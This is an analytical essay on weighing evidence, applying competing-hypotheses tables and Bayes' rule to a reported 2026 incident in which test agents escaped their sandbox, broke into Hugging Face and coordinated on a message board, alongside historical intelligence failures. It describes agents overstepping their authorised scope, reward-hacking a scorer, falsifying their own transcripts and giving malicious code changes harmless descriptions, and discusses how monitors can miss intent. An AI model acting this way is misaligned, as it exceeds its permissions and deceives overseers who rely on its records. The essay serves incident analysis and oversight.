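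1. List all the explanations and the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence.
3. Mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. Remove or play down evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the explanations.
5. Choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring how much there is in its favour.
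6. Check how much the conclusion depends on particular assumptions, and list future observations that would support or undermine it.

Step 5 is there because evidence that supports a favourite explanation often fits its rivals too. The WMD Commission describes an example. Most American agencies thought Iraq wanted some high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. They concentrated on whether the tubes *could* be used for this, and set aside the fact that the dimensions and material exactly matched those of tubes in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996.

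Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have made the agencies list rockets as a separate hypothesis alongside centrifuges. But the tubes were arguably consistent with both explanations, so counting inconsistencies might still not have favored either one. The agencies also needed to ask how much better the tubes fitted one explanation than the other.

Suppose a security tool at an AI developer reports that a software account opened a file of passwords at 3 a.m. Staff then discover three more facts. In the table below, C means a fact is consistent with an explanation and I means it is inconsistent. The percentage beside each letter is an invented estimate of how often the fact would turn up if the explanation were true.

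| | Harmless fault | Outside attacker | Human misuse | Developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account tried the passwords on another server | I (2%) | C (50%) | C (50%) | C (50%) |
| Nobody connected from outside the company | C (90%) | I (10%) | C (90%) | C (90%) |
| The activity stopped when a test run ended | C (30%) | I (2%) | I (2%) | C (60%) |
| **Inconsistencies** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
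| **Probability before these facts** | 90% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| **Probability after them** | 60% | 0.5% | 6% | 34% |

Each figure in the last row is the starting probability multiplied by the three percentages above it, then scaled so that the row adds up to 100 per cent. This assumes that the three facts are independent under each explanation.

Under ACH, the developer's own agents are the leading explanation, because no evidence counts against them. Under Bayes' rule, a harmless fault is still more likely, because faults were 90 times as likely as escaped agents to begin with. But the probability that agents are responsible has risen from 1 per cent to 34 per cent, which is probably enough to justify pausing the test. A useful next step would be to find out whether the test could have made the account try those passwords by accident.

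The choice of columns matters too. If an outside attacker took over the developer's agents by planting instructions in something they read, the incident would fit two columns. Defining each column by who set the goal would avoid this overlap. An explanation also can't be chosen if it has no column. Hugging Face's first public account of the July attack left out the explanation that proved correct, that a developer was testing its own model.

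### Does the method work?

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, after giving a randomly chosen half of them a half-day of training in it. All 50 tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him. By Bayes' rule, the correct tribe had a probability of 46 per cent and the next most likely had 31 per cent.

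| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be assessed |

The trained analysts were more thorough but no more accurate. Fewer of them used the population shares, which are base rates, and ACH gives no guidance on base rates. Someone using ACH to interpret an alert could easily forget how common harmless faults are.

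The trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm from training. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect on accuracy runs from 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, so the trial tested brief training in ACH, not strict use of the method.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts trained in ACH gave marginally less accurate probabilities than untrained colleagues. The data came from a questionnaire that the same 50 analysts filled in after the tribe exercise, so this isn't separate confirmation, and the two papers are best counted as one trial.

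Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a larger trial with 227 participants. They varied the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information, which is closer to what a monitor faces. They found that ACH did not make people's probabilities more coherent, meaning more consistent with basic rules such as adding up to 100 per cent. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so this isn't a direct test of accuracy. An earlier trial with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues review, gives some evidence in ACH's favour. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among those who had some.

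ACH therefore seems useful as a checklist that keeps people from overlooking an explanation or a piece of evidence, but the trials give little reason for choosing an answer by counting inconsistencies. Even rough percentages, combined with base rates, are probably a better guide.

### When silence is evidence

How much silence counts against an event depends on how likely a report would have been if the event had happened. Call that probability *d*. If false reports are rare enough to ignore, hearing nothing multiplies the odds of the event by 1 − *d*. Here is the effect on a monitor who starts with a 20 per cent suspicion:

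| Chance that a real event would be reported (*d*) | Suspicion after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 1% |

People tend to overestimate *d* because they forget how many steps it depends on. Someone has to look in the right place, recognise what they see and decide to report it, and the report has to reach the monitor. If each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, *d* is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Hearing nothing would then lower a 20 per cent suspicion to about 13 per cent.

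Before the Iraq war, the CIA treated a lack of evidence for suspected mobile plants as support for the claim that they existed. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, it argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". If finding the plants would have made analysts more confident that they existed, failing to find them should have made analysts at least a little less confident.

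The CIA's argument is partly right. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the plants exist and, if they do, a 70 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden them too well for inspectors to find. After a failed search, the chance that they exist falls to (0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2), or about 74 per cent. The analyst can now say that the plants must be well hidden if they exist, but should also be less sure that they do.

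Satellite images raised a similar problem by showing a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile plants used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. That was possible, but they would have needed separate evidence of a fake wall before using it to defend his account, because deception could otherwise explain away almost any contrary fact.

### Records that the watched system can alter

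Silence is even harder to interpret when the monitored system can change its own records. METR found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined from July, or about 7 per cent. In these, an agent seemed to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command should have printed a word and then paused, but it immediately returned a different word.

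The true number is probably somewhat higher, because METR's automated search missed several cases the investigators knew about. They also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but couldn't rule it out. They argued that they would have expected to see some cases between crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace, because the gap between the two is large. This is a fairly good argument from silence, since many agents were developing these techniques and sharing them on the message board. METR also saw no messages announcing that such tampering had succeeded, but this is weaker evidence because the investigators hadn't searched thoroughly for them.

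The possibility of tampering weakens a clean record much more than an incriminating one. Suppose 99 per cent of well-behaved agents and 5 per cent of misbehaving agents have clean transcripts. A clean transcript then has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of good behaviour. If a fifth of misbehaving agents clean up their transcripts, the 5 per cent rises to 24 per cent and the ratio falls to about 4. An entry showing misconduct keeps most of its weight, because an agent usually has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself.

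In July the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR saw little interest on their part in changing their chains of thought. Faking the results also required steps that were visible in the transcripts. Future investigators may find less evidence in transcripts, especially if agents expect people to read their reasoning.

The message board may also have been vulnerable to tampering. By 19 July agents had administrator rights on the computers that hosted it, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, partly because they had little reason to, but couldn't rule it out.

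Investigators can introduce errors if they use an AI model to read the records, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change at Hugging Face and had given the change an innocuous description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second Sol agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have *overstated* the problem. Two agents using the same model are likely to have similar biases, so the second opinion was far from independent.

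METR also worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more likely to collude with them. In a summary of the investigation for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That finding came from a sweep of the transcripts that presumably also used Sol, so it needs independent checking. Nobody could have read all the transcripts by hand in the time available, so a reasonable compromise would be for people to read a random sample chosen without Sol and for another developer's model to repeat some of the analysis.

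Separate records can expose some kinds of tampering. METR chose 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which METR used to check its reconstructed timeline. Records at another organisation are usually safer, because an agent would have to break in there to change them. But some agents had broken into another organisation in July, so the safest records would be copies that nobody can edit, made as events happen and stored where the agents can't access them.

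Outside records finally convinced most analysts that Curveball was lying. He claimed to have been at a 1998 accident in Iraq that killed 12 workers. His family said he was abroad at the time, and in January 2004 the CIA obtained travel records that confirmed that he was.

Travel records and network logs can establish where someone was or which computers a program contacted, but they rarely reveal why. Hugging Face's logs could show that agents had broken in and copied its code, but METR needed the agents' messages and chains of thought to work out that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how their test was scored.

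## Allowing for prior beliefs about what an actor intends

In July, people outside OpenAI had none of the agents' messages. Many still held firm views about what the agents intended, and those views depended a good deal on what they already thought of AI and the companies that build it. Bayes' rule requires a prior, so it is reasonable to start from a belief, but it is a mistake to use the same belief twice.

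### Counting a belief once

Suppose three independent reports suggest that a developer's agents are attacking outside computers, and each report is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together, the reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 125.

| Reader | Prior | Ratio given to each report | Probability after three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 10% | 5 | 93% |
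| Sceptic | 0.1% | 5 | 11% |
| Sceptic who counts her prior twice | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.3% |

The worrier and the first sceptic still disagree, but neither has made an error. The last reader could fairly give an attack a low prior because she thought it unlikely, but she was wrong to mark down each report for the same reason. She would need 18 such reports to pass 50 per cent, while the first sceptic would need five. A worrier can make the same mistake in the other direction. If he gives each report a ratio of 10 because it confirms what he expected, he ends at 99 per cent.

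Two people can check whether either has counted a prior twice by comparing their odds before and after the reports. The worrier's starting odds are 111 times the sceptic's, and if both give the reports the same weight, his final odds are still 111 times hers. If she counts her prior twice, his final odds are about 4,100 times hers. A widening gap means they are weighing the reports differently, and they can ask why. The sceptic has a good reason to give a report a low likelihood ratio if the detector often goes off by mistake, but not if she just thinks those agents would never do that, because her prior already includes that belief.

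A sceptic can also lose evidence by dismissing reports one at a time. The first report raises her probability from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If she dismisses this as close enough to nothing and goes back to 0.1 per cent before each new report, she finishes at 0.5 per cent instead of 11. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that people find it easier to hold on to an image of someone if the contradictory information comes bit by bit than if it comes all at once. An organisation can have the same problem without anyone forgetting anything, if different staff handle each report. That seems to have happened at OpenAI between May and July.

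### Why a prior of zero never moves

No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who is certain that agents would never attack an outside company would have to dismiss even complete logs of an attack as forgeries. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice against such priors "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Evidence can overcome a prior that is tiny but not zero. For example, nine independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a prior of one in a million to about 66 per cent.

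People rarely assign a possibility zero probability explicitly, but they often leave it off the list, which has the same effect. Jervis distinguishes three versions of this. A person may have no concept of the thing, may understand the concept but not believe that such things exist, or may believe that they exist but not that this is one of them. British statesmen in the 1930s, for example, knew that a leader like Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis expected a missing concept to be the hardest to correct, but added that people without the concept may respond so badly that they soon realise they have misunderstood something.

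He also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colours, such as red spades. People needed longer to identify these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones, but once they had recognised one, they spotted others much faster. Security teams have probably changed in a similar way since July. A company that found unknown agents in its systems today would very likely ask whether a developer was running a test. However, some teams will now mistake ordinary criminal attacks for the work of escaped agents.

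### When it is reasonable to fit evidence to a belief

Jervis developed these ideas in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He thought it could be rational to interpret new facts in the light of old beliefs, since nobody can interpret a fact without some theory. People also shouldn't abandon a well-supported theory at the first observation that doesn't fit it. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, and put it down to a mistake in his observations. The "star" was Neptune, so he missed the chance to discover a planet, but an astronomer who pursued every odd reading would get very little done.

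Churchill and Chamberlain show how hard it is to tell good judgement from a lucky prior. Jervis argues that both men interpreted each Nazi action to fit what they already believed, and that Churchill, though right, handled evidence much as Chamberlain did. Having predicted the July attack is likewise only modest evidence that someone weighs reports well, since a person who predicts disaster every month would also have been right in July.

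According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes for a US Air Force school, the book considers consistency rational if it comes from well-grounded beliefs about how things in the world fit together. The article suggests checking for unreasonable consistency by looking for beliefs that have no logical connection but all support the same conclusion. For example, in late 1939 the Soviet Union wanted a military base in Finland. Finns who thought granting it would be disastrous also thought the Soviets would back down if refused, while Finns who thought it would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight. But the harm a base would do had little bearing on whether the Soviets would fight for it.

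Beliefs about AI can also come in packages. Someone may believe that the July agents were harmless, that stricter testing would be ruinously expensive and that companies exaggerate what their models can do. Each of these could be true, but they are separate questions, and someone whose answers all favour one policy should probably check them one at a time.

Jervis suspected that expectations distort judgement more than wishes do. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gives wishes a larger role, but argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a reasonable-looking justification for it. Expectations and wishes could both have affected the 27 June decision to let the hacking test continue. An engineer who wanted the test to finish had a reason to see the alert as routine, and so did one who expected a hacking test to produce noisy traffic. Removing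 the pressure to finish would have helped with the wish but not with the expectation.

### Capability or intention?

A monitor can warn when an actor is able to do harm, or wait for signs that it intends to. Jervis defined a state's intention as how it feels it would act in a wide range of future circumstances, whether or not it has a definite plan. A similar definition suits AI, because a monitor can ask how a model would behave in other circumstances without settling whether it has feelings or wants anything.

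Suppose a developer does 1,000 test runs with a model that can break out of its sandbox, and the model tries to do so in five of them. One monitor flags every run because the model has the ability. Another checks the chain of thought for signs of intent. It catches 80 per cent of the attempts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless runs. When the developer tests a new model whose chain of thought reveals less, the same monitor catches only 20 per cent of the attempts.

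| Basis for warning | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 995 | 0 |
| Intention, old model | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Intention, new model | 1 | 10 | 4 |

Warnings based on capability miss nothing, but staff would soon ignore them. Warnings based on intention are far more manageable, but when the monitor begins to misread intentions, the failure is hard to notice because the total number of warnings falls only from 14 to 11. Staff could easily mistake that for a small improvement in the model's behaviour.

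A model's intentions can also depend on how it is run. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, preliminary experiments showed that the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its original level when the models ran with the software and instructions of Codex, the company's coding product, instead of the lighter instructions it uses for research models. Good behaviour with customers would therefore have been poor evidence about how the same models would act in the July tests. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it allowed them to work.

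In military affairs, capability is often a steadier guide than intent, because a government can change its mind overnight but usually needs years to build an army. AI agents, however, can gain capabilities in the middle of a run. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a fixed judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Alabi thinks each new capability should prompt staff to reconsider what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should go on. In July the agents gained new capabilities at least three times: when they reached the internet, got into another company's workspace, and found working Hugging Face credentials.

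The two approaches work better together. Evaluators can use a model's capability to decide how strong the sandbox has to be, since that decision shouldn't depend on guessing what the model intends. They can use signs of intention to choose which of the 1,000 runs to examine first.

### What did the agents want?

People have explained the July attack as reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend), as deliberate deception, and as poor containment by OpenAI. These explanations can all be true at once. Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why they went there, and an agent can hack its reward by deceiving whatever awards the score.

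Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI admitted its role. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes her as saying that "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to groupthink, because people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist, told Scientific American that this was not really a case of running amok. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, argued that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get round internet restrictions and hack into servers, and blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, agreed that the model was trying to do well on an exam but did not find this reassuring, since "The AI itself was the attacker."

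They all wrote before METR published its evidence on 26 August. METR had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
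| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI's report has a different emphasis, stating that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's version is better supported because the agents could already calculate the flag for any task by 11 July, so a stolen answer was worth much less to them than knowing how the scorer would check it. The difference matters for prevention, since hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

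Khlaaf was right that nothing in this looks like malice or rebellion. OpenAI's training records also support her point about faulty rewards. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that it could take full control of the machine, changed the time that way, and received a reward for it.

Her claim about access fits the evidence less well. The instructions told the agents to use one specified flaw against one target. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended, and it saw none that thought the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another conceded that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A faulty reward also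 doesn't rule out a loss of control, since OpenAI needed nine days to find out what its own agents had done.

The evidence on deceiving people is harder to interpret. In its searches, METR found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about how to deceive humans. The clearest examples were malicious files and code changes that agents sent to Hugging Face with harmless-looking descriptions. Of roughly 1,300 agents, between three and six considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did. Some agents did have limits. One wanted to email a researcher from an account it had found on a hacked machine, to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the message board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

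This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents thought an automated scorer was the obstacle and so had little reason to deceive people. If a model willing to deceive humans would show it in only 20 per cent of incidents like this one, seeing no sign of it would multiply the odds of such willingness by just 0.8. METR's remit also excluded whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters for intention in Jervis's sense.

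OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But several of its researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Impossible tasks were not rare in ExploitGym either, so the combination may not stay rare.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* noted that people first discussed the agents' behaviour as getting round safeguards, but by September were citing it as evidence that AI may become difficult to control. METR had reported by then and OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents, which justifies some of this change. But someone who takes a darker view of what happened in July because of September's incidents can't then count July as further evidence for that view.

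### Decisions that don't have to wait for the answer

| Decision | Does it depend on what the agents wanted? |
|---|---|
| Stopping the runs and cancelling stolen credentials | No |
| Warning Hugging Face and other victims | No |
| Isolating the package server properly | No |
| Removing impossible tasks from tests | Partly: it helps most if agents cheat because they are stuck |
| Trusting transcripts in the next investigation | Yes: they are much weaker evidence if agents will deceive people |
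| Giving the model more access, or releasing it | Yes: a general willingness to deceive could appear in other work |

The urgent decisions during an incident don't depend on motive, so a monitor can leave the question of motive for later. Responsibility doesn't depend much on motive either. Bitdefender, a security company, argued that OpenAI should be held responsible for the attack because it failed to isolate its tests, and that argument holds whether the agents were cheating, lying or just exploring.

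### How far to trust a developer's account of itself

A company's statement is strong evidence if the company would probably not make it were it false. Suppose a developer announces that it has found no other break-ins. It would say this 95 per cent of the time if there were none, and perhaps 60 per cent of the time if there were some, because it might have missed them. The likelihood ratio in favour of there being no others is only about 1.6. OpenAI admitted that its on-call staff advised in June that the test did not need to stop. That admission is far stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why a company would invent it.

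Claims about the models' capabilities fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's first announcement of the attack mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which is alarming but also promotes its models. A reader can reasonably believe the part about the failed sandbox and want independent support for the rest.

Outsiders can check a company's account only as well as their data allows. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to share the agents' complete records with independent researchers, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. METR's investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285, which covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They didn't learn that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records until their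 third visit, when they had about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding this, and it kept providing more data. But a report based on the earlier selection would have missed some of the most important evidence about deception.

Other parts of the story still rest on OpenAI's word. No outsider has publicly assessed the agents' attack on the company's own systems. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calling that attack "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode". Outside researchers, not OpenAI, told the public about the agents' posts on the German wiki. That is more reason to doubt that the company's disclosures are complete than to doubt that they are accurate.

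Suspicion can also be counted twice. Distrust of OpenAI is a reason to give its claims less weight, but it shouldn't reduce the weight of everyone else's. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) sensibly warns against accepting the industry's dramatic stories about its own products. But he also denies that the agents were "cheating" or "hacking", and says that OpenAI had not restricted them properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. OpenAI did fail to restrict them. However, Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI, so that evidence didn't come from OpenAI's publicity. The agents also discussed at length, in their own messages, how to cheat the scorer.

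A company's silence about incidents and its disclosure of them can't both be evidence of dishonesty, though some critics treat silence as concealment and disclosures as marketing. Suppose dishonest companies disclose incidents 70 per cent of the time and honest ones 50 per cent. A disclosure is then slight evidence of dishonesty, and silence is evidence of honesty, because honest companies stay silent 50 per cent of the time and dishonest ones only 30 per cent.

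Jervis's book also describes a tendency to see other people's actions as more centralised and planned than they are. OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board on 27 June, but by OpenAI's account its leaders still didn't know about it on 5 July, or didn't grasp what it meant. Outsiders can easily assume that the leaders must have known, but a company that size can fail to act on what its staff know without anyone hiding anything. Since the account comes from OpenAI, an outsider should keep both possibilities open.

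Jervis warned organisations against tying their identity to one theory about other actors, and thought the CIA had developed a view of the world that made espionage seem especially important. A group that exists to warn about dangerous AI could also come to favour a theory that suits its interests, and so could a developer whose business depends on its models being controllable.

### Writing the ratios down first

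The simplest protection against double counting is to decide how much a report would mean before it arrives. Jervis recommends settling in advance what would count for and against a belief, so that surprise becomes a signal to think again. Before a hacking test, staff might write down ratios like these for the hypothesis that agents are acting outside their sandbox:

| Possible report | Likelihood ratio |
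|---|---|
| A port sweep inside the test network | 1 |
| Messages between agents that should be separate | 100 |
| An administrator account that no employee created | 500 |

With a prior of 0.1 per cent, the port sweep of 27 June would have left the probability unchanged, but the message board would have raised it to about 9 per cent. The responders could still have let the test run, but they would have had to explain why 9 per cent was acceptable or why a likelihood ratio of 100 for the message board was too high. Saying that it was only a hacking test would not have been enough.

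The case for doing this is mostly logical. Jervis reports no test of whether it improves anyone's judgement, and the ratios are guesses until a developer has measured how often such reports turn up in harmless runs. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested a related step and found that combining several analysts' probabilities made them more accurate, after each analyst's figures had been corrected to add up to 100 per cent. That suggests asking several people to write down their ratios separately and then combining them.

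A few other habits are cheap enough to try without proof:

- Keep a running total for each hypothesis, so that nobody quietly goes back to the original prior between reports.
- Change the name. Ask what the same report would mean if it concerned a rival developer, and explain any difference.
- List the questions before reading a company's account. In July AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* asked when OpenAI had found out, how long the agents had been loose and whether they had targeted anyone else. OpenAI's August report answers much of this, and with such a list it is easy to see what is still missing.

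Jervis's most demanding suggestion is to assign someone to argue for an unpopular hypothesis, preferably someone who believes it. He thought that only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice that some ships bound for Cuba in 1962 had very large hatches and rode high in the water. This meant that their cargo was bulky but light, and probably missiles. He accepted that such people take resources from other work and cause arguments. At an AI developer, one person assigned to prove that the agents have already escaped would probably be enough, if they can see every team's logs.

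## Intelligence warnings that were received and discounted

Israel's military intelligence has a unit whose job is to argue for hypotheses that other officers reject. Its head warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, might soon start a confrontation. He did not persuade his superiors, and on 7 October Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people. Governments have discounted accurate warnings many times, but they have also received false warnings that they were right to doubt, and it can be hard to tell the two apart at the time.

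### Two surprises in 1941

American codebreakers were reading much of Japan's diplomatic traffic in 1941. In one message that autumn, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where warships were moored in Pearl Harbor. On 27 November Washington told its commanders in Hawaii to expect a Japanese attack somewhere within days. On the morning of 7 December an army radar crew saw a large group of aircraft approaching, but the officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers due from California.

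In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter called clues like these signals, and the irrelevant or misleading information around them noise. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and the November warning named targets in the Philippines and South-East Asia, not Hawaii. American forces had already gone on alert several times, and no attack had followed. Most officials expected Japan to strike closer to its own territory, and doubted that it would start a war it couldn't expect to win. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations". Northridge, in an article for CIA officers also titled *Pearl Harbor*, put more weight on national stereotypes and wishful thinking. In January 1942 an official commission accused the two commanders in Hawaii of dereliction of duty. Four years later a committee of Congress reduced this to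 errors of judgement, and found mistakes in Washington too.

Noise is a poorer explanation for why the German invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 surprised Stalin. Soviet agents in Tokyo and inside the German air ministry had reported that it was coming, and Churchill had warned him in April. Stalin believed that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain, and would make demands first. He also suspected the British of trying to draw him into their war. The Germans gave him evidence for his view by spreading stories that the troops in the east were preparing to invade Britain, or were there to put pressure on Moscow. Hitler also postponed the attack, so several of the predicted dates passed without one. Days before the invasion, Stalin wrote on a report from the air ministry source that the man was a "disinformer".

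Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that German deception worked by making Stalin surer of a wrong explanation, rather than by burying the right one under noise. If so, more reports would not have helped Stalin much, and he needed to look for facts that the wrong explanation could not account for. Stalin allowed no inquiry. His successor Khrushchev blamed him personally in 1956, which was largely fair but convenient for the officials who had told Stalin what he wanted to hear. In March 1941, for example, Stalin's head of military intelligence had advised him that reports of a war that spring were probably British or German disinformation.

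### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the holy day of Yom Kippur. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. The Agranat Commission (1974), chaired by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, found that military intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before the attack. The commission blamed the surprise on three mistakes.

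The best-known explanation for why Israel discounted warnings of the 1973 war is "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Historians generally trace the part about Egypt to good intelligence on what Egyptian leaders had once thought. But President Sadat later settled on a more limited war. Anti-aircraft missiles would protect his troops as they crossed the Suez Canal, so he no longer needed the aircraft that the Israelis were waiting for.

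The second mistake was a promise by Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, that he could always give the army enough warning for an orderly call-up of reserves. The army built its defence plans on this. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, which also made silence from Zeira's staff seem far more reassuring than it was.

Zeira's staff then explained away both deployments, taking the Syrian one to be defensive and the Egyptian one to be an exercise like earlier ones. The exercise theory was plausible. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* cites testimony from an intelligence officer named Bendman that a similar build-up in May 1973 had made the October one look less serious. Zeira had called war unlikely in the spring too, and had been right. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian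 officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers still didn't know two days beforehand that they were going to war, so almost any of them could have sincerely told an Israeli spy that it was an exercise.

| What the Israelis could observe | Likely in an exercise? | Likely before an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian troops gathering at the canal | Yes | Yes |
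| Egyptian officers talking about an exercise | Yes | Yes, if few know the truth |
| Deployments larger than any before | Not very | Yes |
| The Soviet Union evacuating its citizens' families from Egypt and Syria | No | Yes |

The evacuation in the last row should have counted most because, like the message board that OpenAI's responders found in June 2026, it did not fit the harmless explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes a letter in which the commission's chairman faulted Zeira for not fully disclosing the evacuation.

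On 5 October the intelligence branch still rated war as "low probability", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, after new intelligence, Zeira reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., which left the army about nine and a half hours to prepare instead of the roughly two days its plans had assumed.

The commission concluded that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, simply because enemy forces were at full alert and his own were not. It thought the army could act without knowing Egypt's intentions, and that a low probability of war did not justify doing so little. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research from their posts. It cleared the defence minister, who had followed his advisers, and praised Prime Minister Golda Meir for ordering full mobilisation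 on the last morning.

Some writers think the commission blamed the wrong thing. Oren, in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, asks whether the fault lay with intelligence officers or with the politicians who made the decisions. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as a flexible working assumption of the kind every organisation needs. Organisations do need such assumptions, but it is doubtful that this one was flexible. Zeira's head of research testified that he re-examined the conception from time to time, but the commission found that none of his department's documents ever departed from it.

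### Israel before 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, Israel had Hamas's attack plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". Bergman and Goldman's *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago* reports that the plan ran to about 40 pages and described rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Hamas followed the plan closely. The chronology below combines Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a separate Ynet account of the army's main investigations, and Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*.

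| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Intelligence arrives about a plan to break through the defences of the Gaza Division |
| 2018 | Israel obtains an early, more conceptual version; planners receive orders to study it, but little follows |
| May 2022 | Military intelligence obtains the detailed version |
| July 2022 | The head of the operations division orders preparations for a war based on the plan; nobody carries them out |
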